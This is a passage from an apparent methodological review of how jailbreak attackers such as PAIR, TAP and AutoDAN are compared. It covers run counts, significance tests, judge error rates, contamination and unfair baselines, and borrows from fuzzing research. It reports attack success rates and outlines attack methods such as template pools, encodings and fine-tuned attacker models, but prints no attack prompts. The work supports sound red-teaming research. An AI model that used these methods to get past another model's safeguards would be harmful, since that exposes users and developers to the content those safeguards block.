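ASR was the same for every k when the judge's temperature was 0, so the judge's randomness caused the whole fall in the first row. The largest fall in the second row was Crescendo's, from 86% to 32% at k = 10.

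The rule exaggerates how much noise the judge adds, so these figures make the judge look like the main source. A judge that calls a response harmful 90% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). Under a majority vote, the same response would almost always count as a success. Running the judge at temperature 0 is still sensible, although a consistent verdict can be wrong.

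Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that researchers don't need to report the seed if they only want to rank attacks, because the order was the same under all five seeds. For absolute success rates, they recommend averaging over at least three seeds. The evidence for leaving seeds out is weak. They attribute part of the 50-point spread to the evaluation set, which has only ten prompts, so each is worth ten points. If every prompt had an even chance of success, the success rate from one seed would have a standard deviation of 16 points, and the best and worst of five seeds would be about 37 points apart on average.

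Ten prompts are too few to show whether seeds matter for a close comparison, because two attackers with true success rates five points apart would differ by only half a prompt on average. The stable order shows only that the gaps between these attacks were large compared with the noise. An appendix describes confidence intervals based on 1,000 prompts and five seeds, which seems inconsistent with a set of ten. At an ASR of 50% and with five seeds, the usual formula gives a margin of 1.4 points for 1,000 prompts and 14 points for ten. Listing the result for every seed takes little effort and would let readers check the ranking themselves.

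### Why many attempts do not replace many runs

If an attacker learns during a run, its later attempts depend on the chance results of its early ones. Even thousands of attempts from one such run therefore provide less information than the same number of independent attempts.

Zeng and colleagues separate the two kinds of variation. In the methods they study, each run produces something lasting, such as a set of instructions for an agent, and the tester then measures how well it works. An attacker that builds up a pool of jailbreak templates is similar. Let σ² be the variance between repeated measurements of one run's product, and τ² the variance in true quality between the products of different runs. If a tester makes R runs and measures each product m times, the variance of the overall average is

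(τ² + σ²/m) / R.

Measuring each run more times reduces only the σ² part of the variance, while adding runs reduces both the σ² and τ² parts. Suppose τ is 3 percentage points and σ is 4. The average of 100 measurements of one run has a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The average of ten runs measured once each has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, with a tenth of the measurements.

Those values are realistic. Across 1,030 runs of seven methods, Zeng and colleagues found τ between 0 and 12.3 points and σ up to about 4.5. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, picking the best of four methods from one run each would succeed only 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

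How far this applies to an attacker depends on what it keeps from one behaviour to the next. PAIR starts afresh on each behaviour, so a run over 100 behaviours amounts to 100 separate searches, and luck in one doesn't help the others. An attacker that keeps one pool of templates for all behaviours can benefit from a lucky early find throughout the run, so what matters is the number of complete runs.

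### Testing whether a difference is real

With several runs of each attacker, a tester can check whether chance could explain the difference. Fuzzing researchers mostly use the Mann-Whitney U test, which doesn't assume that results follow a bell curve. The tester compares every run of A with every run of B, and U is the number of comparisons in which A did better, with a tie counting as half. The p-value is the probability of a U at least as lopsided if both attackers' results came from the same distribution.

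Suppose five runs of A give success rates of 61, 64, 66, 70 and 71%, and five runs of B give 58, 60, 62, 63 and 67%. A averages 4.4 points higher and has the higher rate in 20 of the 25 pairings of an A run with a B run. The p-value is 0.15, meaning that two equally good attackers would produce a result at least this lopsided about one time in seven.

Dividing U by the number of pairings gives the effect size Â12, which is 0.8 here. It estimates the probability that a randomly chosen run of A beats a randomly chosen run of B, so 0.5 means no difference. Testers need an effect size as well as a p-value, because with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Only 10% of the papers in *SoK* reported Â12. Because Â12 measures how often A wins but not by how much, testers should also report the difference in success rates.

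With only three runs per attacker, the test can't reach significance at the 5% level, however large the difference. Six results can be divided between two attackers in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.10. *SoK* gives the example of one fuzzer that covers 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 units of code and another that covers 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208, an obvious difference that the test can't confirm. Four runs each can reach significance, but only if every run of one attacker beats every run of the other. *SoK* recommends at least ten runs, but 15% of the papers used the test with five or fewer.

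Thirty runs may not be enough either. Klees and colleagues ran two fuzzers, AFLFast and AFL, on the image converter gif2png 30 times each, for a day per run. AFLFast found a median of 51 crashes and AFL found a median of 39, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### How many runs are enough

Zhang and colleagues examined how consistently experiments with 20 runs rank fuzzers. In the spring of 2021, researchers using Google's FuzzBench service had carried out the same experiment nine times, with identical versions of 11 fuzzers on the same 22 targets. Each experiment was meant to have 20 runs of each fuzzer on each target. Zhang and colleagues ranked the fuzzers by median code coverage in each experiment. The ranking stayed the same across all nine experiments on only one target, the image library libpng. In one case, the second-best fuzzer in one experiment came ninth in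 another.

They then estimated how many runs it would take to tell each pair of fuzzers apart, using 20 of the targets. Twenty runs would be enough for about 55% of the pairs. Another 30% would need more than 20 runs, but no more than the pooled data contained (106 to 154 per combination). The remaining 15% would need more than that.

For planning an experiment, they give the approximation

n = 1.80 / (Φ(P / (√2 · CV)) − 1/2)².

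Here n is the number of runs of each fuzzer, and P is the improvement to detect, as a percentage of the baseline's average. CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the baseline's results as a percentage of their average. Φ(x), the standard normal cumulative distribution function, is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. The constant 1.80 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false positive and a 95% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists (the statistical power).

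If results are roughly normal and both fuzzers vary equally, one run of the better fuzzer beats one run of the baseline with probability Φ(P / (√2 · CV)). The formula therefore depends on how far this probability, which Â12 estimates, is above one half.

If an attacker has an average ASR of 60% and a standard deviation of 6 points between runs, its CV is 10%. A 5% improvement would raise the average to 63%. P / (√2 · CV) is then 0.354, Φ is 0.638, and n is 1.80 / 0.138², or about 94 runs of each attacker. A 10% improvement, to 66%, needs about 27 runs of each. Since n depends only on the ratio of P to CV, halving the CV reduces n as much as doubling P does.

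The formula is an approximation that Zhang and colleagues consider valid for ten runs or more. It is also stricter than the standard many researchers use, which is 80% power with a two-sided test that allows for either attacker being better. Under that standard, the constant is 1.31 and the number of runs needed falls from 94 to about 69.

Work on AI agents has produced similar numbers. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents on open-weight models. When results were averaged over three runs, the weaker combination of agent and model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. The table lists the paper's estimate alongside those from Zeng and colleagues, who assume 80% power.

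| Comparison | Difference to detect | Runs of each |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet tasks (Zeng and colleagues) | 3.4 points | about 5 |
| Command-line tasks (Zeng and colleagues) | 3.4 points | about 23 |
| Command-line tasks (Zeng and colleagues) | 1.2 points | about 181 |
| Two coding agents on the same model (*Identical Runs, Different Results*) | 0.0053 on a scale from 0 to 1 | about 66 |
| Attackers with a CV of 10% (formula from Zhang and colleagues) | 5% of the average | about 94 |

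Across the 171 published results that Zeng and colleagues examined, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the benchmark, since five may be plenty on one and 20 may be too few on another.

### Comparing attackers behaviour by behaviour

Some behaviours are harder than others for every attacker. If the tester tests A and B on the same behaviours, subtracting B's result from A's on each one and analysing the differences removes much of the variation caused by difficulty. When the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

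Wang shows how much this can help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half of them, the smallest difference an unpaired comparison can detect is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging several answers to each problem lowers this to 8, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

A paired comparison also needs the result for each behaviour, which overall success rates leave out. In the HarmBench comparison by He, Wen and colleagues, TAP failed on 17 of 200 behaviours after 100 calls and Best-of-N failed on eight. Suppose TAP also failed on all eight behaviours that Best-of-N failed on. Their results would then differ on nine behaviours, all in favour of Best-of-N, and a simple sign test, which treats each difference as a coin toss, would give a p-value of 0.004. If the failures didn't overlap at all, 17 differences would favour Best-of-N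 and eight would favour TAP, for a p-value of 0.11. The same totals can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on how much the failures overlap.

Repeated attempts at one behaviour are not independent evidence about the attacker's general ability. The intra-class correlation measures this dependence as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between behaviours. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting it for agents. With m attempts at each behaviour and an intra-class correlation of ρ, the standard correction divides the total number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

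Suppose a tester makes ten attempts at each of 100 behaviours and ρ is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 1,000 attempts are equivalent to about 182 independent observations. Making 100 attempts at each behaviour would raise that only to 198, and no number of attempts at the same behaviours would raise it above 200. One attempt at each of 1,000 behaviours would give 1,000 independent observations.

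The two imaginary attackers from the discussion of ASR@K are the extreme cases. The attacker with a 20% chance of success on every behaviour has a ρ of 0, so every attempt counts in full. The attacker that always succeeds on a fifth of the behaviours and never on the rest has a ρ of 1, so a second attempt at any behaviour adds no information.

Ignoring this makes error bars too narrow. Miller found that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times what the usual formula gives. The problem seems widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Messing that found that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

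The clustered bootstrap accounts for both pairing and clustering. From a list of 100 behaviours, it draws 100 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It takes all of both attackers' attempts on each behaviour drawn and calculates the difference in ASR. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form a 95% confidence interval. Drawing individual attempts instead would bring back the error that clustering causes. If the attackers carry what they learn from one behaviour to the next, the bootstrap should also draw whole runs at random, because resampling behaviours from a single run doesn't measure how much results vary between runs.

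### Many attackers, many comparisons

A benchmark with 11 attackers has 55 pairs to compare. Even if all the attackers were equally strong, two or three pairs on average would differ significantly at the 5% level. Repeating the comparisons on 22 targets would produce about 60 false differences in 1,210 tests.

Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The more lenient Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the differences counted as real, which suits an exploratory study better. The library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every pair of models, so researchers can't run all the tests and then correct only for the ones they choose to report.

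Correcting for multiple comparisons makes small numbers of runs even less useful. With 55 pairs, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0009. A two-sided Mann-Whitney test needs at least seven runs of each attacker to reach that. With six, the p-value is too high even if every run of one attacker beats every run of the other. A tester who cares mainly about one comparison, such as a new attacker against the best existing one, can avoid much of this correction by naming that comparison before the experiment starts.

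### When enough runs cost too much

This many runs may be impractical. Under the time limit in *Agent Hacks Agents*, running two attackers 94 times each on 100 scenarios could take more than 3,100 hours, or about 130 days, if the attacks ran one after another. Some pairs need far more runs. Zhang and colleagues estimate that telling one pair of fuzzers apart on libpng would take 29,378 runs of each.

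They accept that thousands of runs are not feasible. Rather than simply asking researchers for more runs, they recommend a small pilot study on many candidate targets to find the ones that show clear differences between fuzzers, followed by a large experiment on those. In red teaming, a pilot would quickly rule out a target that both attackers break on almost every behaviour or on almost none.

Using a pilot to pick targets with large gaps between attackers is good advice, but it carries two risks. A tester could keep the targets on which a favoured attacker happened to win the pilot. Even an honest choice of targets with large gaps will overstate how much attackers differ on targets in general. The tester should therefore set a selection rule in advance that doesn't depend on which attacker is ahead, leave the pilot runs out of the final analysis, and limit the claim to targets of the kind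 selected.

A pilot can also give a rough estimate of the CV for the formula. With five runs and normally distributed results, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the measured one. Since the number of runs needed grows roughly with the square of the standard deviation, the calculated number of runs could be too high by a factor of nearly three or too low by a factor of eight.

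Experimental design can also reduce the compute a comparison needs. Pairing results by behaviour requires no extra runs if both attackers are already tested on the same list. When the claim is about behaviours in general, testing new behaviours is more informative than making further attempts at old ones. Shorter runs use less compute, and Zhang and colleagues found in two programs that fuzzing speed varied less between runs early on, but attackers may rank differently after a short run than after a long one.

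A comparison needs a very large number of runs only when the difference is small compared with the noise. A safety team choosing between two attackers may not care about a gap that takes 29,378 runs to detect. It can decide beforehand on the smallest difference that would change its choice, say five points, and plan enough runs to detect that. If the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −5 and +5 points, the team can treat the attackers as equally strong and choose the cheaper one.

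## The choice of starting prompts, targets and baselines

Even with 30 runs of each fuzzer, the winner can depend on the file they start from. AFLFast's large lead over AFL on nm came from runs that started from an empty file. When Klees and colleagues started both from a small valid file, a compiled "hello world" program, the medians after a day were 24 and 23 crashes, a difference that chance could easily explain. Other programs gave other patterns:

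| Program | Empty file: AFLFast | Empty file: AFL | Valid file: AFLFast | Valid file: AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm | 1,239 | 448 | 24 | 23 |
| objdump | 29 | 6.5 | 6 | 5 |
| cxxfilt | 1,400 | 540.5 | 1,364 | 572.5 |
| FFmpeg | 369.5 | 382.5 | 129 | 102 |

AFLFast's lead disappeared on nm, shrank on objdump and hardly changed on cxxfilt. These three programs are part of binutils, a package that AFLFast's designers had used in their own evaluation, starting from an empty file. AFLFast had no significant advantage from an empty file on the image and video programs gif2png and FFmpeg. The most extreme result came from a version of AFL with its coverage feedback switched off, which found no crashes in FFmpeg from an empty file and 5,000 from a valid one, far more than either of the full fuzzers.

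Describing a starting file only as "valid" is also too vague for others to repeat the test. The fuzzers AFL and AFLFast each found around 100 crashes in FFmpeg from one valid video and fewer than five from another. Klees and colleagues therefore recommend trying several starting files and publishing them. They recommend including an empty file, because any program that reads files can take it as input.

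In *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022) compared four fuzzers on lcms, a colour-management library, and reversed the ranking by changing only where the starting files came from. With files that LibFuzzer had generated in earlier campaigns, AFL++ came first and LibFuzzer last, and a run of AFL had an 85% chance of beating a run of LibFuzzer. With files that AFL had generated, that chance fell below 1%, and AFL came last. Wolff and colleagues had suspected that a fuzzer is at a disadvantage when it starts from the kind of files it produces.

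The choice of target programs also affects how fuzzers rank. Going from the smallest to the largest of the 11 programs tested improved AFL++'s rank among the four fuzzers by about one place and worsened LibFuzzer's by about one. A benchmark made up mostly of small programs would therefore favor LibFuzzer.

### What an attacker is given before it starts

The simplest starting prompt for a red-teaming attacker is the plain harmful request with no template around it. Most attackers start with more. PAIR, for instance, comes with three sets of instructions for the model that writes its prompts, each built around one style of persuasion. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) tested each set on 100 HarmBench behaviours against the open model Mistral-7B. After three rounds of revision, the success rates were 53%, 55% and 69%. A new attack that scored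 60% would beat PAIR with two of the sets but not with the third.

For 88% of the behaviours, at least one of the three sets of instructions worked. Maple and colleagues take this as evidence that different instructions work on different behaviours, and they want papers to report the combined figure. But using all three sets triples the number of attempts, and running the best set three times might have produced part of the gain.

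Attackers also differ in how many hints they get. Their instructions often include worked examples chosen by a person, and during the run they may see the target's full answer, the judge's score or only a pass or fail. *Jailbreak Mimicry* (2025) gives a rough idea of how much examples can help. On 200 requests, an attacker model fine-tuned to disguise requests succeeded 81% of the time with one prompt per request. Llama-3-8B, told only to reframe the request, succeeded 12% of the time. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the two attackers, so measuring the effect of hints still requires a test that changes nothing else. Until then, a fair comparison should at least give the attackers the same kind of feedback and list the examples each one received.

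### The model that drives the attacker

Papers that compare attack methods sometimes run each method with a different attacker model. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), PAIR used Vicuna-13B to write its prompts, a persuasion attack used Qwen3-30B, and a rewriting attack used the target itself. If one of these attacks wins, the reason could be its method or the model it used.

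In *Fair ASR*, where all seven language-model attackers shared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, He and colleagues repeated the tests with another model of the same size, Mistral-7B-Instruct. These are the average success rates over five targets, with up to 100 target calls per behaviour:

| Attacker | JailbreakBench, Qwen (%) | JailbreakBench, Mistral (%) | HarmBench, Qwen (%) | HarmBench, Mistral (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
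| ReNeLLM | 99.4 | 99.4 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 77.2 | 66.4 | 65.9 | 67.9 |
| TAP | 71.6 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 60.6 | 67.0 | 61.7 | 66.8 |
| PAIR | 54.4 | 62.6 | 60.8 | 65.4 |
| AutoDAN | 44.2 | 36.8 | 27.7 | 49.0 |
| GPTFuzzer | 39.8 | 32.0 | 43.7 | 40.0 |

He and colleagues conclude that their main findings survive the change. That is fair for ReNeLLM, which stays at the top, but the middle of the ranking is less stable. Rainbow Teaming drops from second to fourth on JailbreakBench, and AutoDAN overtakes GPTFuzzer on HarmBench. Success rates against individual targets change more than the averages. With Mistral in place of Qwen, AutoDAN's success rate on JailbreakBench falls from 65% to 18% against GPT-4o but rises from 26% to 50% against Llama-3.1-8B.

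Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Best-of-N uses no attacker model, yet its HarmBench average differs by 2.9 points between the two sets of results. TAP's 2.7-point rise on HarmBench is therefore hard to attribute to the new model, but AutoDAN's 21.3-point rise is too large to dismiss as chance.

Comparing two models of the same size doesn't show how a much more capable one would perform. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, 2025) ran four attacks on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. An attacker model's average success rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. A new method using this year's model will therefore tend to beat an old method using an old model, even if the method itself is no better.

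Attacker models sometimes refuse to attack, as the model behind the Dreadnode agent did. To prevent this, Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned every attacker model on about 1,500 harmful examples before testing it. That makes sense for a study of capability, because otherwise a capable model that often refuses would look like a weak attacker. A safety team that plans to use the ordinary version of a model needs results with the refusals left in. The team should also log refusals separately, because when an attacker model refuses to write a prompt, nothing may reach the target, and counting only target calls would miss the wasted effort.

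### Do the behaviours represent the claim?

Content validity is the extent to which a test's items represent what the test is meant to measure. A driving test made up of questions about engine repair would have poor content validity, even if examiners marked it consistently. In red teaming, the items are the behaviours, and each should be one that the target's developer wants to prevent.

Some of the requests that Chu and colleagues wrote to violate providers' policies do not clearly violate them. Chouldechova and colleagues point to three in the adult-content category, which ask for tips on using adult dating apps, how adult websites structure paid subscriptions and how adult performers manage their online presence. Answering these would not violate the policies under any reasonable reading. Among the requests about politics, they judged seven borderline and two harmless. Several of these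 only asked whether the model could help with a forbidden task, so a model that answered "yes" would not yet have done anything wrong.

The 160 requests, sent without disguise, succeeded between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. In some categories the rate reached 80% to 94% on some models. These rates were a warning sign before anyone ran an attack. They could mean that the models were very unsafe, but harmless requests would produce them too.

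Harmless items also distort a comparison between attackers. Suppose 40 of 100 behaviours are so innocuous that any attacker succeeds on them, while attacker A succeeds on 30% of the other 60 and attacker B on 60%. Their overall rates are 58% and 76%, so a 30-point gap on the behaviours that matter shrinks to 18 points. To identify the harmless items, the tester has to read the requests against a written policy, because removing every request that works undisguised would also remove any dangerous ones the target complies with.

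Duplicates cause a related problem, because a request that appears in ten versions counts ten times as much as a request that appears once. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, contains enough near-duplicates that Nguyen and colleagues used a reduced set of 50 requests.

Two respected lists of prompts can show very different gaps between the same attackers. He et al. tested two methods that don't use an attacker model against GPT-4o: DeepInception, a set of fictional templates, and CipherChat, a set of encodings. CipherChat led by 96% to 34% on HarmBench, but by only 79% to 65% on JailbreakBench. HarmBench was harder for DeepInception and JailbreakBench was harder for CipherChat, so no single adjustment for difficulty would make the results agree. Claims about harmful requests in general therefore need results from more than one list.

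### Tuning on the test set, contamination and held-out tests

An attacker is tuned on the test set when its designers adjust it using the same behaviours that later determine its score. Chouldechova and colleagues call the resulting figure an in-sample success rate. It measures how often the attacker succeeds on those behaviours, which doesn't establish how often it would succeed on new ones.

The bias can be large when designers choose the best of many templates. Suppose an attacker has 50 templates, each with a true success rate of 50%, and its designers try them all on 100 behaviours. Each measured rate has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the results are independent, the best template will score about 61% on average by luck, then fall back to about 50% on new behaviours. As defined in the GPTFuzzer paper, the success rate of the single best template is also measured on the same behaviours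 used to choose it.

Some attackers learn during the test by design. *Red-TTT* (2026) describes one that updates its model's weights while it attacks each behaviour. With 120 samples per behaviour, its average success rate was 72.4%, compared with 55.9% for a Best-of-N baseline. This result is legitimate as long as every sample used for learning counts towards the 120, because a real attacker could do the same. If the designers first practised on the test behaviours and left those samples out of the budget, they would be tuning on the test set. They still need separate behaviours for choosing settings before the test, such as how fast the model learns.

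Contamination happens when test material gets into a model's training data. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a new version of a system on the benchmark used to test the old one. The benchmark is then no longer a valid way to compare the two versions, even though the test procedure hasn't changed. In a comparison of attackers, a target trained to refuse the published requests would make every attacker look weaker than it would on new ones. If an attacker model had been trained on successful jailbreaks for those requests, only the attackers that use that model would look stronger.

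The usual remedy is to test on held-out behaviours, which the designers have not used during development. *Jailbreak Mimicry* scored its fine-tuned attacker on 200 of them. If the list contains near-duplicates, a random split is not enough, because one version of a request can end up in the training set and another in the test set. The tester should group similar requests first and hold out whole groups. A private list written after the attacker was finished would also guard against contamination for as long as it stays unpublished.

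Testing on held-out behaviours doesn't measure how an attacker performs on other targets. The 200 prompts from *Jailbreak Mimicry* succeeded 81.0% of the time on GPT-OSS and 79.5% on Llama 3, but only 66.5% on GPT-4 and 33.0% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some of this variation reflects how robust each target is. In *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built prompts on one model and tried them on others. The most transferable attack succeeded about 43% of the time on average, but prompts from several attacks, including PAIR, did better after transfer than on the model they were built for. A drop on a held-out target is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester runs the rival attacker on that target too.

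Fuzzing researchers have had the same worry about their benchmarks. Wolff and colleagues report that developers ran more than 100 experiments on AFL++ with Google's FuzzBench within two years, which raised concerns that they were fitting the fuzzer to the benchmark. One set of fuzzing guidelines suggests developing a fuzzer on one group of programs and confirming the result on another.

### Unfair baselines

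A new method can also win because its designers ran the old one badly. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers in *SoK* and found that 20% left out at least one relevant competitor and 3% left out the fuzzer they had built on. Eight papers divided computing resources unequally. One gave the new fuzzer twice as many processor cores as its rivals, and four gave the new method preparation time that didn't count towards its time limit. Half of the 150 papers didn't disclose which starting files they used.

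The researchers could run experiments for seven of the eight papers whose claims they could not fully reproduce, but their PolyFuzz experiments covered only the starting files.

| Fuzzer | What Schloegel and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| MemLock | The claimed crashes in one program appeared only under an undocumented memory limit. On three programs it found three bugs and AFL found four. |
| SoFi | Essential code was missing, so they could not run it. Developers had rejected all seven vulnerabilities it claimed in modern browser engines. |
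| DARWIN | It had the highest median coverage on 4 of 18 programs; its paper reported 15 of 19. |
| FuzzJIT | It covered 2% to 12% less code than its rival Fuzzilli; its paper reported 16% to 33% more. |
| EcoFuzz | It led on its own measure, but covered less code than its rivals in all but one comparison. |
| PolyFuzz | For one program, the published files gave it 58 starting inputs and a rival 39. |
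| Firm-AFL | Missing files and instructions limited the comparison to 8 of 11 targets, and the baseline won on one. |
| FishFuzz | Its lead over AFL++ on one program fell from 8.4% to 1.7% under a neutral measure of coverage. |

Schloegel and colleagues picked papers whose evaluations had caught their attention, so their results don't mean that all fuzzing papers would fail. Some of the causes are also uncertain. Schloegel and colleagues suspect that FuzzJIT's designers compared it with an outdated version of Fuzzilli, but the designers did not reply. PolyFuzz's designers said they had used the same starting files for all fuzzers but had not kept them. PolyFuzz's own set covered 814 units of code at the start, while its rival's covered 218, so using different sets would have affected the comparison.

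One useful baseline differs from the new method in a single respect. The fuzzer DARWIN, for example, uses an evolutionary algorithm to decide how to mutate inputs. Schloegel and colleagues replaced that algorithm with random choices and kept everything else the same. The two versions did not differ significantly, so the evidence doesn't show that the algorithm caused DARWIN's lead over older fuzzers. A red-teaming version of this test would keep an attacker's model, templates and budget, but pick the next template at random.

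Red-teaming studies often run the same baseline with different settings. He and colleagues ran PAIR as one chain of up to 100 revisions, Nguyen and colleagues as three chains of up to three revisions each, and Maple and colleagues as one chain of up to three. Such choices can change which attack scores higher. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests against Vicuna-7B, their rewriting attack led DeepInception by 32 points when it could draw up to 25 responses from the target and DeepInception could draw only one. When they limited both attacks to five responses, DeepInception led by 50 points. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

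Maple and colleagues propose a simple measure of how far a headline result departs from an attack's typical result:

(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

A value of 0 means that every setting does equally well. The reported value for PAIR on Mistral-7B is 0.425, but the mean used to calculate it includes runs limited to one or two rounds, which had fewer attempts. When every run has three rounds, the value is only 0.14. The measure is more informative for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a code and sends the request in it. Its best setting reached 81% on Mistral-7B, while the mean over 36 settings was 16%. A baseline that used an arbitrary setting of that attack would be easy to beat.

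A very low baseline score deserves a check before anyone treats it as a weakness of the method. With Qwen as the attacker model, He and colleagues record 0% for Rainbow Teaming against gpt-oss-120b on HarmBench but 47% on JailbreakBench. The difference may come from the behaviours in each benchmark, or the attack may have failed to run properly on HarmBench. Reading a few dozen of the attack's prompts and the target's responses would probably show which explanation is right.

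### A common start or each attacker's best set-up

To compare attackers, a tester can reasonably either give them all the same starting prompts, model and feedback, or let each one use whatever suits it best within the same overall budget.

The first design tests the search method by comparing how well attackers use the same materials. Researchers need this comparison to tell whether a new idea works. But the same start is not always neutral, as the reversal on lcms shows, and some attackers can't use what others need. GPTFuzzer, for example, needs a pool of templates, which PAIR has no way to use. If both had to begin with the plain request, GPTFuzzer would lose much of its method.

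Letting each attacker use its best set-up tests the whole product, including its templates, which is usually the comparison a safety team needs when choosing a tool. It can be unfair, though, because designers know their own attacker well and may tune it for weeks but tune its rival for only an afternoon. To limit this imbalance, the tester can allow each attacker the same number of trial settings, choose among them using separate development behaviours, and invite the rival's designers to suggest a configuration.

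The best set-up may also depend on the target. ReCode, an attack built by He and colleagues, includes a step that wraps the request in code. With 20 target calls, that step raised the success rate from 49% to 85% on GPT-5 but lowered it from 57% to 46% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a tester picks the better version for each target after seeing these scores, the result is in-sample again.

Wolff and colleagues offer a less arbitrary way to choose a common starting point. For each of 24 trials per program, they drew a new random set of starting files from a large pool and gave the same set to all four fuzzers. No fuzzer had better files than another in any trial, and the results did not depend on a single set that happened to favor one of them. They could also measure how each fuzzer's rank changed as the starting files covered more code.

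Red-teamers could copy this design by drawing a fresh sample of templates for each run and giving it to every attacker that can use templates. This adds little work, because the comparison needs repeated runs anyway, though varying the starting templates may increase the spread of results. They should then compare attackers within each draw, for the same reason that it helps to compare them behaviour by behaviour. They also need to choose the pool carefully, because random sampling won't remove the bias if most of the templates came from one attacker's past successes.

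The two designs can rank agents A and B differently and both be valid. If A wins from a common start and B wins when each uses its best set-up, A probably has the better search method and B the better templates or model. A team that needs results this month should use B, and a researcher might try A's search with B's templates.

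## Errors by the judge that decides what counts as a success

An attack success rate is calculated from the judge's verdicts, so it depends on the judge as well as the attacker and the target. Changing the judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the same attack, the rates were 64% and 36%.

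### How errors bias a success rate

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge records as successes. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it records as successes. Precision is the share of recorded successes that are real.

Let α be the attacker's true success rate with one attempt per behaviour. A share α of the attempts really succeed, and the judge records a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − α fail, and the judge wrongly records a fraction FPR of those. The expected success rate is therefore

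E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

Solving for α gives a correction:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen formula from 1978, which estimates how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show how large the bias is. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, an attack has a true success rate of 50% against each of two targets, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of the responses from each. For one target, the judge's TPR is 0.76 and its FPR is 0.16, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5, or 46%. For the other, the rates are 0.90 and 0.30, and the expected ASR is 60%. The correction gives 50% for both. Two equally strong attackers could also appear 14 points apart if the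 judge's error rates differed this much between their results.

If the judge's error rates are the same for both attackers, the better one still scores higher on average, but the gap shrinks. With a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30, a true gap of 10 points is measured as 6.

Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. The two kinds of error cancel only when the true success rate α equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). *ATTCK-R* (2026), which presents a jailbreak that unfolds over a long conversation, estimates that its judge has an FPR of 12% and a TPR of 85%, and that this shifts its success rates by about 2.5 points. With those values, the error is that small only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%. A true rate of 90% would appear as 78%, and a true rate of 10% as 19%.

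Precision also depends on how often the attack works. With the same judge, 88% of recorded successes are real if half the attempts succeed, but only 13% are real if 2% succeed. Most recorded successes against a well-defended model may therefore be false.

### Why error rates differ between attackers

Some attacks add strings of nonsense to a request, which can make the target produce confused text that only looks like compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues cite research in which such responses triggered false positives in common judges. In another case, a judge flagged responses that contained only a special token. Errors can also depend on the target. An earlier Claude model declined requests in an unusual way that two judges often mistook for compliance.

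Judges also miss real successes for superficial reasons. *Know Thy Judge* found that changing the style of a target's output increased, by up to 24 percentage points, the share of harmful responses that a judge missed on the same dataset. *Judge Reliability Harness*, from RAND, tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none reliable on all of them. Changes in formatting or wording were enough to cause errors.

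A judge's confidence is a poor guide to where it makes errors. For *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), people rechecked 10% of the replies from 12 models. They agreed with the judge least on the models with the highest attack success rates, and the judge's average confidence had little relation to how often they agreed. Those models were small, and one gave incoherent replies 31% of the time, so the low agreement may be due to the quality of the text.

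### False positives add up over attempts

Suppose a target never misbehaves, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. After 100 attempts, the probability of at least one recorded success is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. ASR@100 would then be about 63% for an attacker that had achieved nothing. This is how it grows for other error rates:

| Judge's FPR per response | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
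|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 63.4% | nearly 100% |
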